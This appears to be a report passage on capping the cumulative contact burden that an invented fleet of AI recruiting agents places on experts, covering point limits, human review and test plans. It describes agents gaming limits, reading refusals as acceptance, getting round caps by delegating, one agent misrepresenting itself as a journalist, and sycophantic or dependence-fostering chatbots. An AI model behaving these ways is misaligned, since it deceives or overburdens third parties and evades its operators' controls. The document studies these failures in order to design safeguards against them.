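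If the company ranked these contacts by its own benefit, it would send the follow-up, which is worth more to it than the other two combined, and the expert would travel to the wrong address. If it ranked them by value to the expert per point, it would send the correction that day and the new offer four days later, after the cooldown.

The company can't know these values exactly, but it could ask a sample of experts to rank types of message and use the same ranking for everyone. Agents shouldn't estimate the values, because each has a reason to exaggerate its own message's value. The ranking should affect only which act goes first, not how many points each act counts for.

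### When agents treat the limit as a target

Advertising software often has the opposite aim from a burden limit. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains how to spread a campaign's budget evenly over its lifetime. An advertiser usually wants to spend the whole budget, whereas unused points in an expert's allowance are time that the expert kept. An operator that adapts advertising software to control contacts could easily end up with a system that tries to use up each expert's allowance.

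The company can give its agents a reason to leave points unused by charging each client project for the points it uses. At $10 a point, an agent wouldn't send a 2-point follow-up that its client valued at $15, even if the expert had heard nothing all year. Unlike the threshold in LinkedIn's plan, this price wouldn't fall to zero when there was plenty of room under the limit. The company would still need the limit, because a wealthy client might pay for any number of calls.

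Agents also don't need to know how many points a person has left. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes software that limits how much a company's staff can use AI models. Every response includes the share of the allowance they have used, and the software typically sends a warning at 90% and blocks further use at 100%. This information helps people plan their own work, but an agent that learns an expert has 3 points left may look for a way to use them. The fleet's software should tell an agent only whether a proposed act can go ahead, and should send any warnings to staff.

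For the same reason, the company shouldn't judge agents by how many experts they contact or let them carry unused points into a later period. It should track the average burden as well as the highest. Suppose that before the limit, experts bore an average of 3 points in 30 days and a few bore more than 10. If nobody exceeds 10 afterwards but the average rises to 6 with the same number of experts, the limit has protected those few, but the total burden has doubled. Unless the extra contacts were clearly worthwhile, the company should raise the price of a point or lower the limit.

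## What to leave to the model's judgment

The invented fleet's software can stop an agent from taking an expert past 10 points. But it would let an agent send a cheerful follow-up to an expert with only 2 points who has just written that their father died. A language model would probably identify the follow-up as inappropriate, although it wouldn't have the expert's point total. The company needs both the software limit and the model's judgment, and it has to decide which can overrule the other.

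A company that deploys an agent has much more control over the software that enforces the limit than over the model. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains the model, and the company can only choose which model to use and give it instructions. A new version of the model may interpret a hesitant reply differently from the old one, but the limit stays the same until the company changes it.

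### What a model can't know from one session

A session is one continuous run of the model, in which it can use only the text the software gives it and whatever it looks up. The agent might see the client's request, the expert's web page and the current email thread. Without notes from earlier sessions, it could introduce itself to the same expert twice. Such notes would prevent that, but they wouldn't show what the other 49 agents have sent or how many other companies have written to the expert that week.

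Without a shared count, the agents could try to allow for one another by guessing. Suppose all 50 are considering a 1-point email to the same expert, and each has a one-in-five chance of sending it. They would send 10 emails on average, but there is a 42% chance that the expert would get more than the limit of 10. If each agent's chance were one in ten, that risk would fall to about 1%, but the agents would send only half the allowed emails on average. At those odds, if only five agents were interested in the expert, there would be a 59% chance that none of them would write.

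### What a counter can't know

A count of 2 points is the same whether the expert is glad to hear from the company, grieving or furious. People also refuse in ways that a keyword list would miss. "I think I've done my share of these" is a refusal, and "Who gave you my address?" probably is too. A filter for "stop" would miss both, and it might block an expert who asked about a bus stop.

A counter also can't detect emergencies. If an expert writes that a patient has reacted badly to a client's drug, somebody needs to act immediately, but the message adds nothing to the expert's burden record.

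A model can usually recognise all of these, but an agent that is trying to fill an interview has a reason to read a hesitant reply as a yes. The company should therefore have a separate model, which isn't trying to fill interviews, read each reply. If that model can't tell whether the expert has refused, it should assume so. This might lose the company an interview, but it avoids writing again to someone who has already said no.

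### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants its models to behave, compares clear rules with good judgment. Rules are predictable and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, but they can have bad results in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, but favours rules where errors would do serious harm, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. One unwanted email does little harm, but the other two reasons apply to contact limits. An agent can't judge the total burden on a person if it can't see that total, and a client who wants an interview has good reason to argue for one more call.

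Anthropic wants Claude to meet the standards of a good professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. The number of people affected is a poor measure of burden that builds up, because it makes 40 emails to one person look less harmful than 40 emails to 40 people. Considering severity should correct for this, since the one person loses two hours, but an agent that sends only one of the 40 emails has no reason to consider the harm severe.

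Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, so Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and asking which response would be the best policy for all of them. Because this exercise varies the person making the request, it might show that emailing a relevant expert once is a good policy in general without revealing that 50 agents are about to email the same expert. An agent could instead ask what would happen if every agent that found this expert wrote, but it would be guessing again. Anthropic also points out that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so the agents' guesses may go wrong together, and all 50 might write, or none.

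None of these passages addresses the total burden that separate acts place on one person. Anthropic has a short list of things Claude must never do, but the example in *Claude's new constitution*, giving significant help with a bioweapons attack, is a very different kind of harm.

In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others", which covers third parties but probably not a few unwanted emails. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

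Two of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec concern third parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social norms. Neither that summary nor KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the Spec's new guidance on memory, mentions a rule on the total burden placed on one person. "Foreseeable consequences" could arguably include that burden, but only when the agent knows about the other requests, such as 49 earlier emails to the same expert.

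OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide on their own to impose limits for the good of society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, so an operator that wants a per-person limit should state it explicitly.

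Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that OpenAI had moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of the Spec to one that users can explicitly override. This may change little in practice, because users could already permit a lot. But the user wants the expert's time, so a principle the user can override is weak protection for the expert. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

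Some of the new guidance would still help the invented fleet. Mowshowitz notes that GPT, OpenAI's model, shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating, so an agent that has reached the limit shouldn't ask an outside scheduling service to phone the expert instead. KIberblick reports that preferences GPT infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, so inferring that an expert enjoys calls wouldn't allow an agent to exceed a limit in the company's instructions. GPT also shouldn't claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has. Similarly, an agent shouldn't promise an expert that the company won't write again until the software has confirmed the entry on the suppression list.

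These are aims rather than guarantees, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Why a courteous email isn't enough

The agent emails that Kgomo collected show the limits of good manners. All four senders disclosed that they were AI, and Christopher, the iLands agent that offered a memo, added that "no is a complete answer". Kgomo asks separately whether an email is relevant, whether the recipient invited it, and whether the sender respects a refusal. Christopher's email was relevant, but Kgomo hadn't invited it, and its polite last line couldn't show what the agent would do after a refusal.

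Even if Christopher kept its promise, Kgomo would have to write back to make use of it, and the other agents on the platform hadn't promised anything.

In the invented fleet, a courteous agent that sends one honest email and stops unless the expert replies adds 1 point to the expert's burden, instead of the 8 for a complete approach. But all 50 agents could still write to the same expert, who would have to send 50 refusals to answer each email politely.

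### An expert at 9 points asks a question

An operator could give the model no say over the limit, show it the count and let it decide, or send difficult cases to a human. To compare these designs, suppose an expert in the invented example has 9 points, 8 from a complete approach and 1 from a privacy notice. The expert then asks, "How long would the interview take?"

**A fixed limit** stops any optional contact that would take the expert past 10 points, and the model can't raise it. It has the advantages that Anthropic sees in clear rules. It also gives some protection against manipulation by third parties, the model's own failures, and harmful instructions from users or developers, which are the three sources of risk that the new Spec lists, according to Mowshowitz. A client could persuade an agent that the expert won't mind another call, but the software would still block the call.

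A fixed limit typically fails by blocking something the person wants. If the software added 1 point for every email, the agent could answer the expert's question, which would bring the total to 10. If the expert then asked about the fee, the agent couldn't reply until some points had expired. The fleet avoids this by adding no points for a reply that an expert asked for. The software can check that the expert has written since the agent's last message, then allow one reply without adding points.

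It is harder to check that the reply only answers the question. An agent could add an offer from another client, or end every answer with a new question to keep the expert replying. The separate model that reads incoming messages could also check outgoing replies, and the software could count the usual points for any reply that contains a new request.

If the model can see the count, it can weigh the 9 points against the other information it has. A sensible agent would put the length of the interview, the fee and how to book in one email, so that the expert didn't have to write again. It would also drop any follow-up it had planned. If the expert clearly wanted more contact, the agent could go slightly over the limit, which would sometimes be the right decision.

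A model might make too many exceptions to the limit. If each of 50 agents considered contacting the expert and had a one in 50 chance of wrongly going over the limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would do so, assuming their mistakes were independent. An agent might also use the last point for an unrelated offer, or leave the question unanswered because 9 seemed too high. And if the agent could see which contacts made up the count, it might tell the expert about another client's project. KIberblick describes a similar concern in the Spec, where a user has told GPT about her pregnancy and GPT must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues.

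The company can get most of the benefit without showing agents the expert's count. It can instruct them to answer every question fully and ask for nothing in return, whatever the count is.

**A soft threshold** sends the case to an employee once an expert reaches, say, 8 points. The employee can approve further contact, even above 10 points. They can also phone the client to check a claim, take responsibility for an exception and deal with an emergency nobody had planned for. But the employee would add nothing to a reply about the length of an interview, and an expert who asked about it on Friday evening might have to wait until Monday for an answer.

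When review fails, it is usually because the reviewer gets too many cases and approves nearly all of them. If 500 experts reach the threshold in a month and each case takes six minutes, the reviews take 50 hours. If the reviewer approves a phone call in 95% of the cases, 475 experts end up with at least 13 points despite the company's limit of 10.

Human review can also cover the wrong decision. Sam Ellis, an agent in Kgomo's collection, presented itself as a journalist and told Toby Ord that a human operator reviewed its decisions about what to publish. As Kgomo points out, this doesn't mean a human had approved the email to Ord.

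KIberblick describes a better example from the Spec. An agent pays bills automatically but asks a human first if the bank details have changed. That happens rarely, software can detect it, and a mistake could be expensive. A possible medical emergency also deserves immediate attention, although a model has to detect it. A count of 8 points is a much weaker reason to interrupt someone. The employee should see the expert's exact words as well as the agent's summary, because the summary may be slanted toward getting the contact approved.

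### Letting judgment only reduce contact

For the invented company, the best arrangement is a fixed limit on contacts that software enforces and an agent can't override. The agent can still use its judgment to hold back from a contact that the software allows. The company's existing exceptions still apply.

The table shows how this would work for five messages from an expert at 9 points. The count is the same in every case, so the model has to decide what to do from the content alone.

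| The expert writes | What the agent does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| "How long would the interview take?" | Answers fully and asks for nothing | Allows one free reply |
| "Can you call me at four?" | Makes that call | Allows one free call at that time |
| "Who gave you my address?" | Answers the question and stops recruiting | Blocks optional contact from all 50 agents until an employee decides whether it was a refusal |
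| "My father died on Sunday." | Drops the request and doesn't follow up | Pauses optional contact from all 50 agents for as long as an employee decides |
| "A patient of mine reacted badly to your client's drug." | Passes the message on immediately | Alerts an employee, day or night |

European data-protection law generally entitles people to know where a company got their address, so the agent should tell an expert who asks, even if the expert also wants no further contact.

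The model will sometimes misread a message and block an expert who would have liked to be interviewed. The employee can correct this by reading the expert's message, without contacting the expert again. Agents shouldn't be able to lift a block themselves, because an agent that needs someone to interview would have a reason to decide that the expert hadn't meant to refuse.

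## Testing for harm that shows only in the total

The invented company now has a 10-point limit, a burden record and a model that reads every reply. Before its 50 agents write to real experts, it needs to test whether these measures keep anyone from being overburdened. Developers usually test an agent by giving it tasks and scoring each result. All 40 emails that Sebo received could pass such a test.

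### Why scores for single acts miss the harm

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" to mean risk that develops through repeated use of AI, often without any single clearly harmful event. In one example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But if the assistant endorses the same version of events in every session and learns which explanations the person accepts, the person may find it harder and harder to consider other explanations.

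They give three reasons why safety work tends to overlook such harm. First, it is hard to see. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of independent judgment leaves no such evidence. Second, its causes are unclear. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Third, it is hard to measure. Researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and decide how large a change matters. Even then, an average may hide a group that is doing badly.

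Li and colleagues call it "trajectory neglect" when a developer concludes that a system is safe for sustained use because none of the sampled outputs was unacceptable. Longer test conversations don't prevent this mistake if the developer scores only the last answer.

The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and is mostly about people who choose to talk to an assistant. The three difficulties are somewhat different when agents contact strangers. Visibility is much less of a problem, because the company records every email and only has to add them up by person. Causes may be harder to establish, because an expert who stops answering research requests may be tired of requests from this company or from the nine others that wrote the same month. For measurement, points show how much contact each expert got, but the company still has to ask people whether it was too much.

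### Measures for people instead of acts

For each expert, the company should find the highest 30-day total in the review period. It can then report the maximum of these totals, their 99th percentile (the level that 99% of experts don't exceed), the share of experts over the limit, and, among experts who refused contact, the share the fleet contacted again.

Suppose the company reviews three 30-day periods from before it had a limit. In each period, its agents contacted a list of 1,000 experts with 1,000 first emails, 400 follow-ups and 100 calls, for a total of 2,300 points. In period 1, nobody got more than one complete approach of 8 points. In period 2, 20 experts got two complete approaches each. In period 3, five experts got four each.

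| Measure | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points per act | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Average points per expert | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 99th percentile | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Maximum | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Share of experts over 10 points | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |

Neither average changes. The 99th percentile shows the problem in period 2 but not the one in period 3, because five people are less than 1% of the list. The maximum shows both, but it depends on a single person and could be a recording error. The share over the limit makes period 3 look better than period 2, although the worst-affected experts in period 3 bore twice as much. The company needs all of these figures.

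It should also report both the number and the share of people over the limit. If the agents in period 2 had sent one email each to 9,000 more people, the share over the limit would have fallen from 2% to 0.2%, and the 99th percentile from 16 points to 3, even though the same 20 experts would still have borne 16 points each.

Repeat contact after a refusal needs its own measure because even one more point of burden can be a serious failure. There should be no repeat contact, apart from the few exceptions on the company's list. If 60 experts have refused and the fleet has contacted none of them again, that is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

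An agent can accept a refusal graciously and still contact the person again, so a tester can't judge it by its reply alone. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines assistants and AI companions that contact their users unprompted. In the systems it describes, software creates an occasion to write, for example after a long silence, and a model decides what to produce. How firmly a user's response limits the next contact depends on whether the software or the model has the final say. One companion system, dylan-heartbeat, sends whatever the model writes straight to the user's phone unless the model explicitly chooses to stay silent. A tester has to refuse such a system and then wait to see whether it writes again.

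### How many people to check

If a share *h* of the people an agent contacts are hotspots, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes none of them is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ

With 1 hotspot in every 1,000 people, a sample of 500 misses them all about 61% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 misses them all 37% of the time. The company would have to check about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

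A sample with no hotspots is therefore weak evidence that none exist. If the company checks 500 people and finds no hotspots, the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. Among 20,000 people, that would be 120 hotspots.

Software can check every expert's total, so the company doesn't have to sample its own points. But a human has to do some checks, such as reading whole email threads, interviewing experts, or looking for cases where the record lists one person as three.

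Reviewers can find overburdened people faster by sampling emails and then looking up everything each recipient has received. Suppose one person in 1,000 gets 40 emails and everyone else gets one. That person receives 40 of every 1,039 emails, or nearly 4%, so a random sample of 77 emails has a 95% chance of including at least one of those 40. The reviewer still has to look up each recipient's history, because someone who read only the 77 emails would probably find nothing wrong.

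### Long experiments with ads and notifications

Counting the eight emails an expert got doesn't measure how they affected the expert's patience. Advertising and social media companies have run some of the longest experiments on how people respond to repeated demands on their attention.

Google wanted to know whether people who saw poor ads gradually learned to ignore ads in general, an effect it called ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test, in which one group gets a change and another doesn't, can't easily answer this. If people who see more ads click on a smaller share of them, they may have learned to ignore ads, or the extra ads may be worse.

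*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang) describes two solutions. One was to add a period at the end of the test in which both groups saw the same ads, so that any remaining difference had to come from their earlier experience. Google used a similar period before the test to check that the groups had started out alike. The disadvantage was that Google learned nothing about the long-term effect until the treatment ended, usually after about three months.

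The other solution gave results every day. Google showed the changed ads to a second group, but chose its members again each day from people who almost always saw the normal ads. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads and differed only in what they had seen before.

The invented company could use the first method by limiting one group of experts to one email a month and another to one a week, then sending both groups the same invitation after three months. If 10% of the first group reply and only 6% of the second do, the extra emails have probably made people less willing to answer.

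Google tried ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads. In each case, people's willingness to click gradually settled at a new level. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that this shift depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. Google then halved the ad load on its mobile search pages over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, and acknowledge that a short test might have supported showing more ads.

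Facebook had a similar experience in a year-long experiment with notifications. It sent some users only a few, such as those it predicted they would rate most highly, and at first these users visited less. According to a post by Meta's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), use gradually recovered and eventually rose above where it would have been with more notifications. If Facebook had stopped the experiment early, it would have concluded that sending fewer notifications reduced use.

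Meta later sent fewer notifications on Instagram too. Meta (2022) reports that it cut the volume substantially, with no decline in engagement, by choosing notifications likely to change whether a person visited. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a way to make notifications less repetitive, which reduced their number again and raised engagement rates.

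Experiments that remove ads from Facebook have found much smaller effects. For years, Facebook showed no ads in the newsfeeds of a random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared how much users with and without ads valued Facebook. They measured this through offers to deactivate users' accounts, which gave users a reason to answer honestly. They found no significant difference among 53,083 users. The researchers suggest that ads either bother people fairly little or have benefits, such as helping people discover products, that make up for the annoyance.

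Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, got a similar result by a different method. They had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension, which recorded their normal use for six weeks and then hid 82% of the ads for some of them. This raised their time on Facebook by only 6% and didn't change how much money they wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks. The extension kept hiding ads for about 13 more weeks, and the effect on use stayed small.

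These results are good evidence against assuming that every extra message does lasting damage, but they don't show that experts would put up with more emails. A Facebook user can scroll past an ad, whereas a notification or a phone call interrupts. People also go to Facebook for their friends and have no close substitute for it, so they may dislike the ads and still use it just as much. An expert who receives unwanted emails gets no such service in return.

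Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found differences between users that an average would hide. Ads made up about 13% of the typical user's feed, but 67% of the daily variation in that share came from lasting differences between users. The same people tended to see more ads on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers think the platforms show more ads to people whose use is less sensitive to ads. If agents learned from replies in a similar way, several companies could overload the same experts.

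The main lesson for the invented company is that a two-week test would be too short to show whether the limit is low enough, though it could show that agents are breaking it. Google needed about three months to measure what people had learned, and Facebook's result changed direction within a year.

### Harm to users that a contact count can't show

An agent can also gradually harm the person who uses it. A limit on contacts does little to prevent this because the user starts most of the conversations. A reply that someone asked for scores 0 points on the invented fleet's scale, so a person who asked a chatbot for reassurance 50 times a day would have a total burden of zero.

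Repeated reassurance is a known problem for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), since going along with their compulsions typically makes the symptoms worse. Yet a single reassuring answer would look kind to almost any reviewer. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) examines online posts by people with OCD about using AI. One person wrote that asking ChatGPT for reassurance "feels like an addiction". Another reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering such questions, and a third said an AI had encouraged their compulsions.

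The evidence on dependence in general is mixed. In a four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. But as Li and colleagues point out, the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so the trial can't show that heavier use caused the harm. People who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

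Other trials varied how the chatbot behaved and did find effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal workings so that it encouraged a relationship with the user more or less strongly. In one trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

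In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. People also became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern.

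This is a pattern in people's ratings, not a clinical diagnosis, and some of the 23% had talked to the colder versions. But the trials show an effect that a short test would miss. A month of talking to the relationship-seeking versions made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, while a single conversation had no significant effect.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) studied AI that readily affirms whatever the user thinks. In its longest study, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with an AI every other day for three weeks or were in a control group that didn't. Those who got the affirming version felt better after their conversations than those who got a neutral one. By the end, however, they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 on a 7-point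 scale compared with 5.70, though they didn't spend less time with others. A developer who scored each conversation by how the user felt afterwards would have chosen the affirming version.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a much longer study, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People whose use remained intensive and personal tended to have lower wellbeing and to spend less time with others in person. The study was observational and nearly two-thirds of participants dropped out, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the trials.

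Heavy use is also a poor measure of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for dependence in real conversations, identifies a key question as what happens when the AI is unavailable. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day but manages well without it isn't dependent by this standard. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year personal account of using ChatGPT to cope with panic attacks, suggests tracking whether a person stops checking their symptoms and whether the same worry returns later. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around long-term wellbeing, recommends asking consenting users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation.

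An operator can use these ideas to decide what to measure. The operator of a health assistant, for example, could ask volunteers a month later whether they still had the worry, how often they had checked, and how they would cope if the service were down for a week. It shouldn't simply cap the number of conversations, because that would also cut off people who benefit. Timed reminders, such as those California and New York require for companion chatbots, don't address repeated reassurance. Li and colleagues suggest that when someone repeatedly asks for confirmation, an assistant should preserve uncertainty and invite other explanations.

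Some warning signs appear in single replies. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), AI systems passed only 1.7% of the time when tested on avoiding messages that may encourage the user to come back or keep talking. A developer can find and reduce such messages without waiting a month, but would still need a longer study to learn whether users are better off.

### Tests of agents over many sessions

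*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that most existing evaluations of agents score a session without considering what the agent remembered or forgot from earlier ones. An agent that forgets a refusal between two sessions could therefore get full marks in both sessions.

Some newer tests connect the sessions. *π-Bench* (2026) simulates one user with a stable job, routines and preferences through 20 sessions, each with its own task, and later requests may depend on earlier ones. The invented company could adapt this design by simulating one expert whom a different agent contacts in each of 20 sessions. It would score the expert's total burden and whether any agent wrote after the expert had refused.

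*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested whole populations of agents for 15 days, in five simulated towns of ten agents each. The towns had the same rules and starting conditions but different models. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes, and all ten survived. The town running on Grok 4.1 Fast lost all its agents within four days. A town with mixed models had three survivors, and some models behaved differently there than among copies of themselves.

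The towns differed visibly within the first week, so early figures can provide a warning, but they are less reliable as a forecast. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, while crime in the town running on Gemini 3 Flash kept rising throughout. Newer models may behave quite differently, but the design supports testing a fleet as a whole, with the same mixture of models the operator will use.

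Testers should also check the software limit rather than rely on an instruction to the agents. In Zhang and colleagues' customer-service tests, telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users by only 16%, whereas even a fixed cap of three questions reduced it by 36%.

### A test plan for the invented fleet

The company can start without contacting anyone, by running the past year's logged emails and calls through the new software in their original order and checking which ones the limit would have stopped. This requires good logs. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes an agent system that its developer ran over 23 days, argues that nobody can trust a long-running agent if they can't reconstruct its decisions afterwards.

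The company should also add cases to the log where it already knows the correct result:

| Case added to the log | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Two agents each try to use an expert's last 2 points at the same moment | Only one follow-up goes out |
| Three agents email the same expert at three different addresses over two weeks | One count of 3 points |
| An expert reaches 10 points on 31 January, and an agent plans an email for 1 February | The software refuses the email |
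| An expert writes, "I think I've done my share of these" | No further optional contact from any agent |
| The burden record is unavailable for an hour | Optional contact stops, but required notices go out |

A replay can't show how agents would react to the limit. If the software had stopped a call in March, the agent might have phoned someone else, and the rest of the year would have gone differently.

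**Simulated recipients** can fill part of that gap. The company invents 3,000 experts, with web pages and inboxes that it controls, and lets all 50 agents recruit from them for 90 simulated days. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar precaution. The researchers tested shopping and other consumer agents only on invented businesses and their own inboxes, so that no real person had to deal with an agent that wasn't ready.

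A few of the invented experts should be easier to find than the rest, with long publication lists and public phone numbers, because a simulation in which every expert has a similar web page would probably produce no hotspots. Others should reply slowly, refuse politely or change their address halfway through.

The company should run the simulation many times. If a dangerous combination of events occurs in one run out of 20, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten runs, and the company would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Some runs should have the limit switched off, to show how much contact the agents would make without it. If the agents would rarely take anyone above 3 points, the limit may be doing little. If they often try to exceed 10, the company should change what it rewards them for as well as blocking them.

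Tests with simulated experts can show whether the agents obey the limit, but not whether 10 points is too many for a person. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated users with OCD who keep asking for guarantees. This is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot keeps giving them, but it can't establish how the answers would affect a real patient. Li and colleagues make the same point about simulated distress and dependence, and conclude that claims about effects on people need evidence from real people.

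**A small release** should therefore come next. The company might begin with five agents and 200 experts for 30 days, mainly to catch failures that the simulation missed. It can then compare limits of 10 and 5 points over three months. The experts haven't agreed to be in an experiment, so neither group should get more contact than the company's survey found acceptable. A group with no limit would be useful for comparison but unfair to the people in it.

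If both groups shared the same agents, an agent that reached the 5-point limit with one expert could contact an expert in the 10-point group instead. The test itself would then increase contact with the 10-point group, making the lower limit look better than it is. To avoid this, the company can randomly assign whole medical specialties to one group or the other and give each group its own agents.

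At the end of the three months, every expert who hasn't refused contact gets the same invitation, as in Google's final period. The company compares how many in each group reply, counting those who refused contact during the three months as not replying. It also asks a random sample from each group whether the amount of contact was acceptable. The sample should include people who never replied, and the survey email should count towards each recipient's points.

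The comparison needs a large sample. Suppose 7% of experts refuse further contact under the lower limit and 10% under the higher one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 1,360 experts in each group, and more if experts in the same specialty tend to react alike. With only 300 experts in total, it could reliably detect a difference only if refusals more than doubled, from 10% to about 22%. A company with so few experts should choose the lower limit unless it has good evidence that the higher one is harmless.

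**Complaints** will reveal some problems sooner than a survey. Complaint forms usually require people to identify the message at fault, which someone who has received too many acceptable messages can't do. Li and colleagues recommend letting people report a whole sequence without identifying one offending sentence. The invented company could add a link to every email, labeled "I am hearing from you too often", that requires no explanation. An employee would then read the expert's full history, including any contacts under other addresses.

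The company should write **stopping rules** before the release begins, while nobody is yet under pressure to fill a particular interview.

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| An agent makes optional contact with someone who has refused | Stops all optional contact until it finds and fixes the cause |
| Ordinary contacts take any expert above 10 points | The same |
| Five of the first 200 experts complain | Stops new approaches and reviews those experts' histories |
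| More than 10% of surveyed experts find the contact unacceptable | Lowers the limit |
| Agents' refused requests double within a week | Has an employee look for the reason |

The complaint rule has to allow for chance. If 1% of experts would complain even about a well-run fleet, there is about a 5% chance that five or more of the first 200 will complain and stop the release unnecessarily. If the true rate is 4%, the rule will stop the release about 90% of the time. The first two rules need no such allowance, because the software is supposed to make the events they check for impossible.

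All this testing requires information about people who never asked to be studied. Li and colleagues warn that looking for harmful patterns mustn't become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. For most of the plan, the company needs only dates, points and refusals, which it already keeps. It should store survey answers separately and delete them once it has the results.

The company should repeat the replay and the simulation whenever it changes the model, the agents' instructions or the point values. It should also keep a small group of experts on the 5-point limit for at least a year after the full release. Comparing this group with the other experts could show whether the others are slowly becoming less willing to answer, even if nobody complains.
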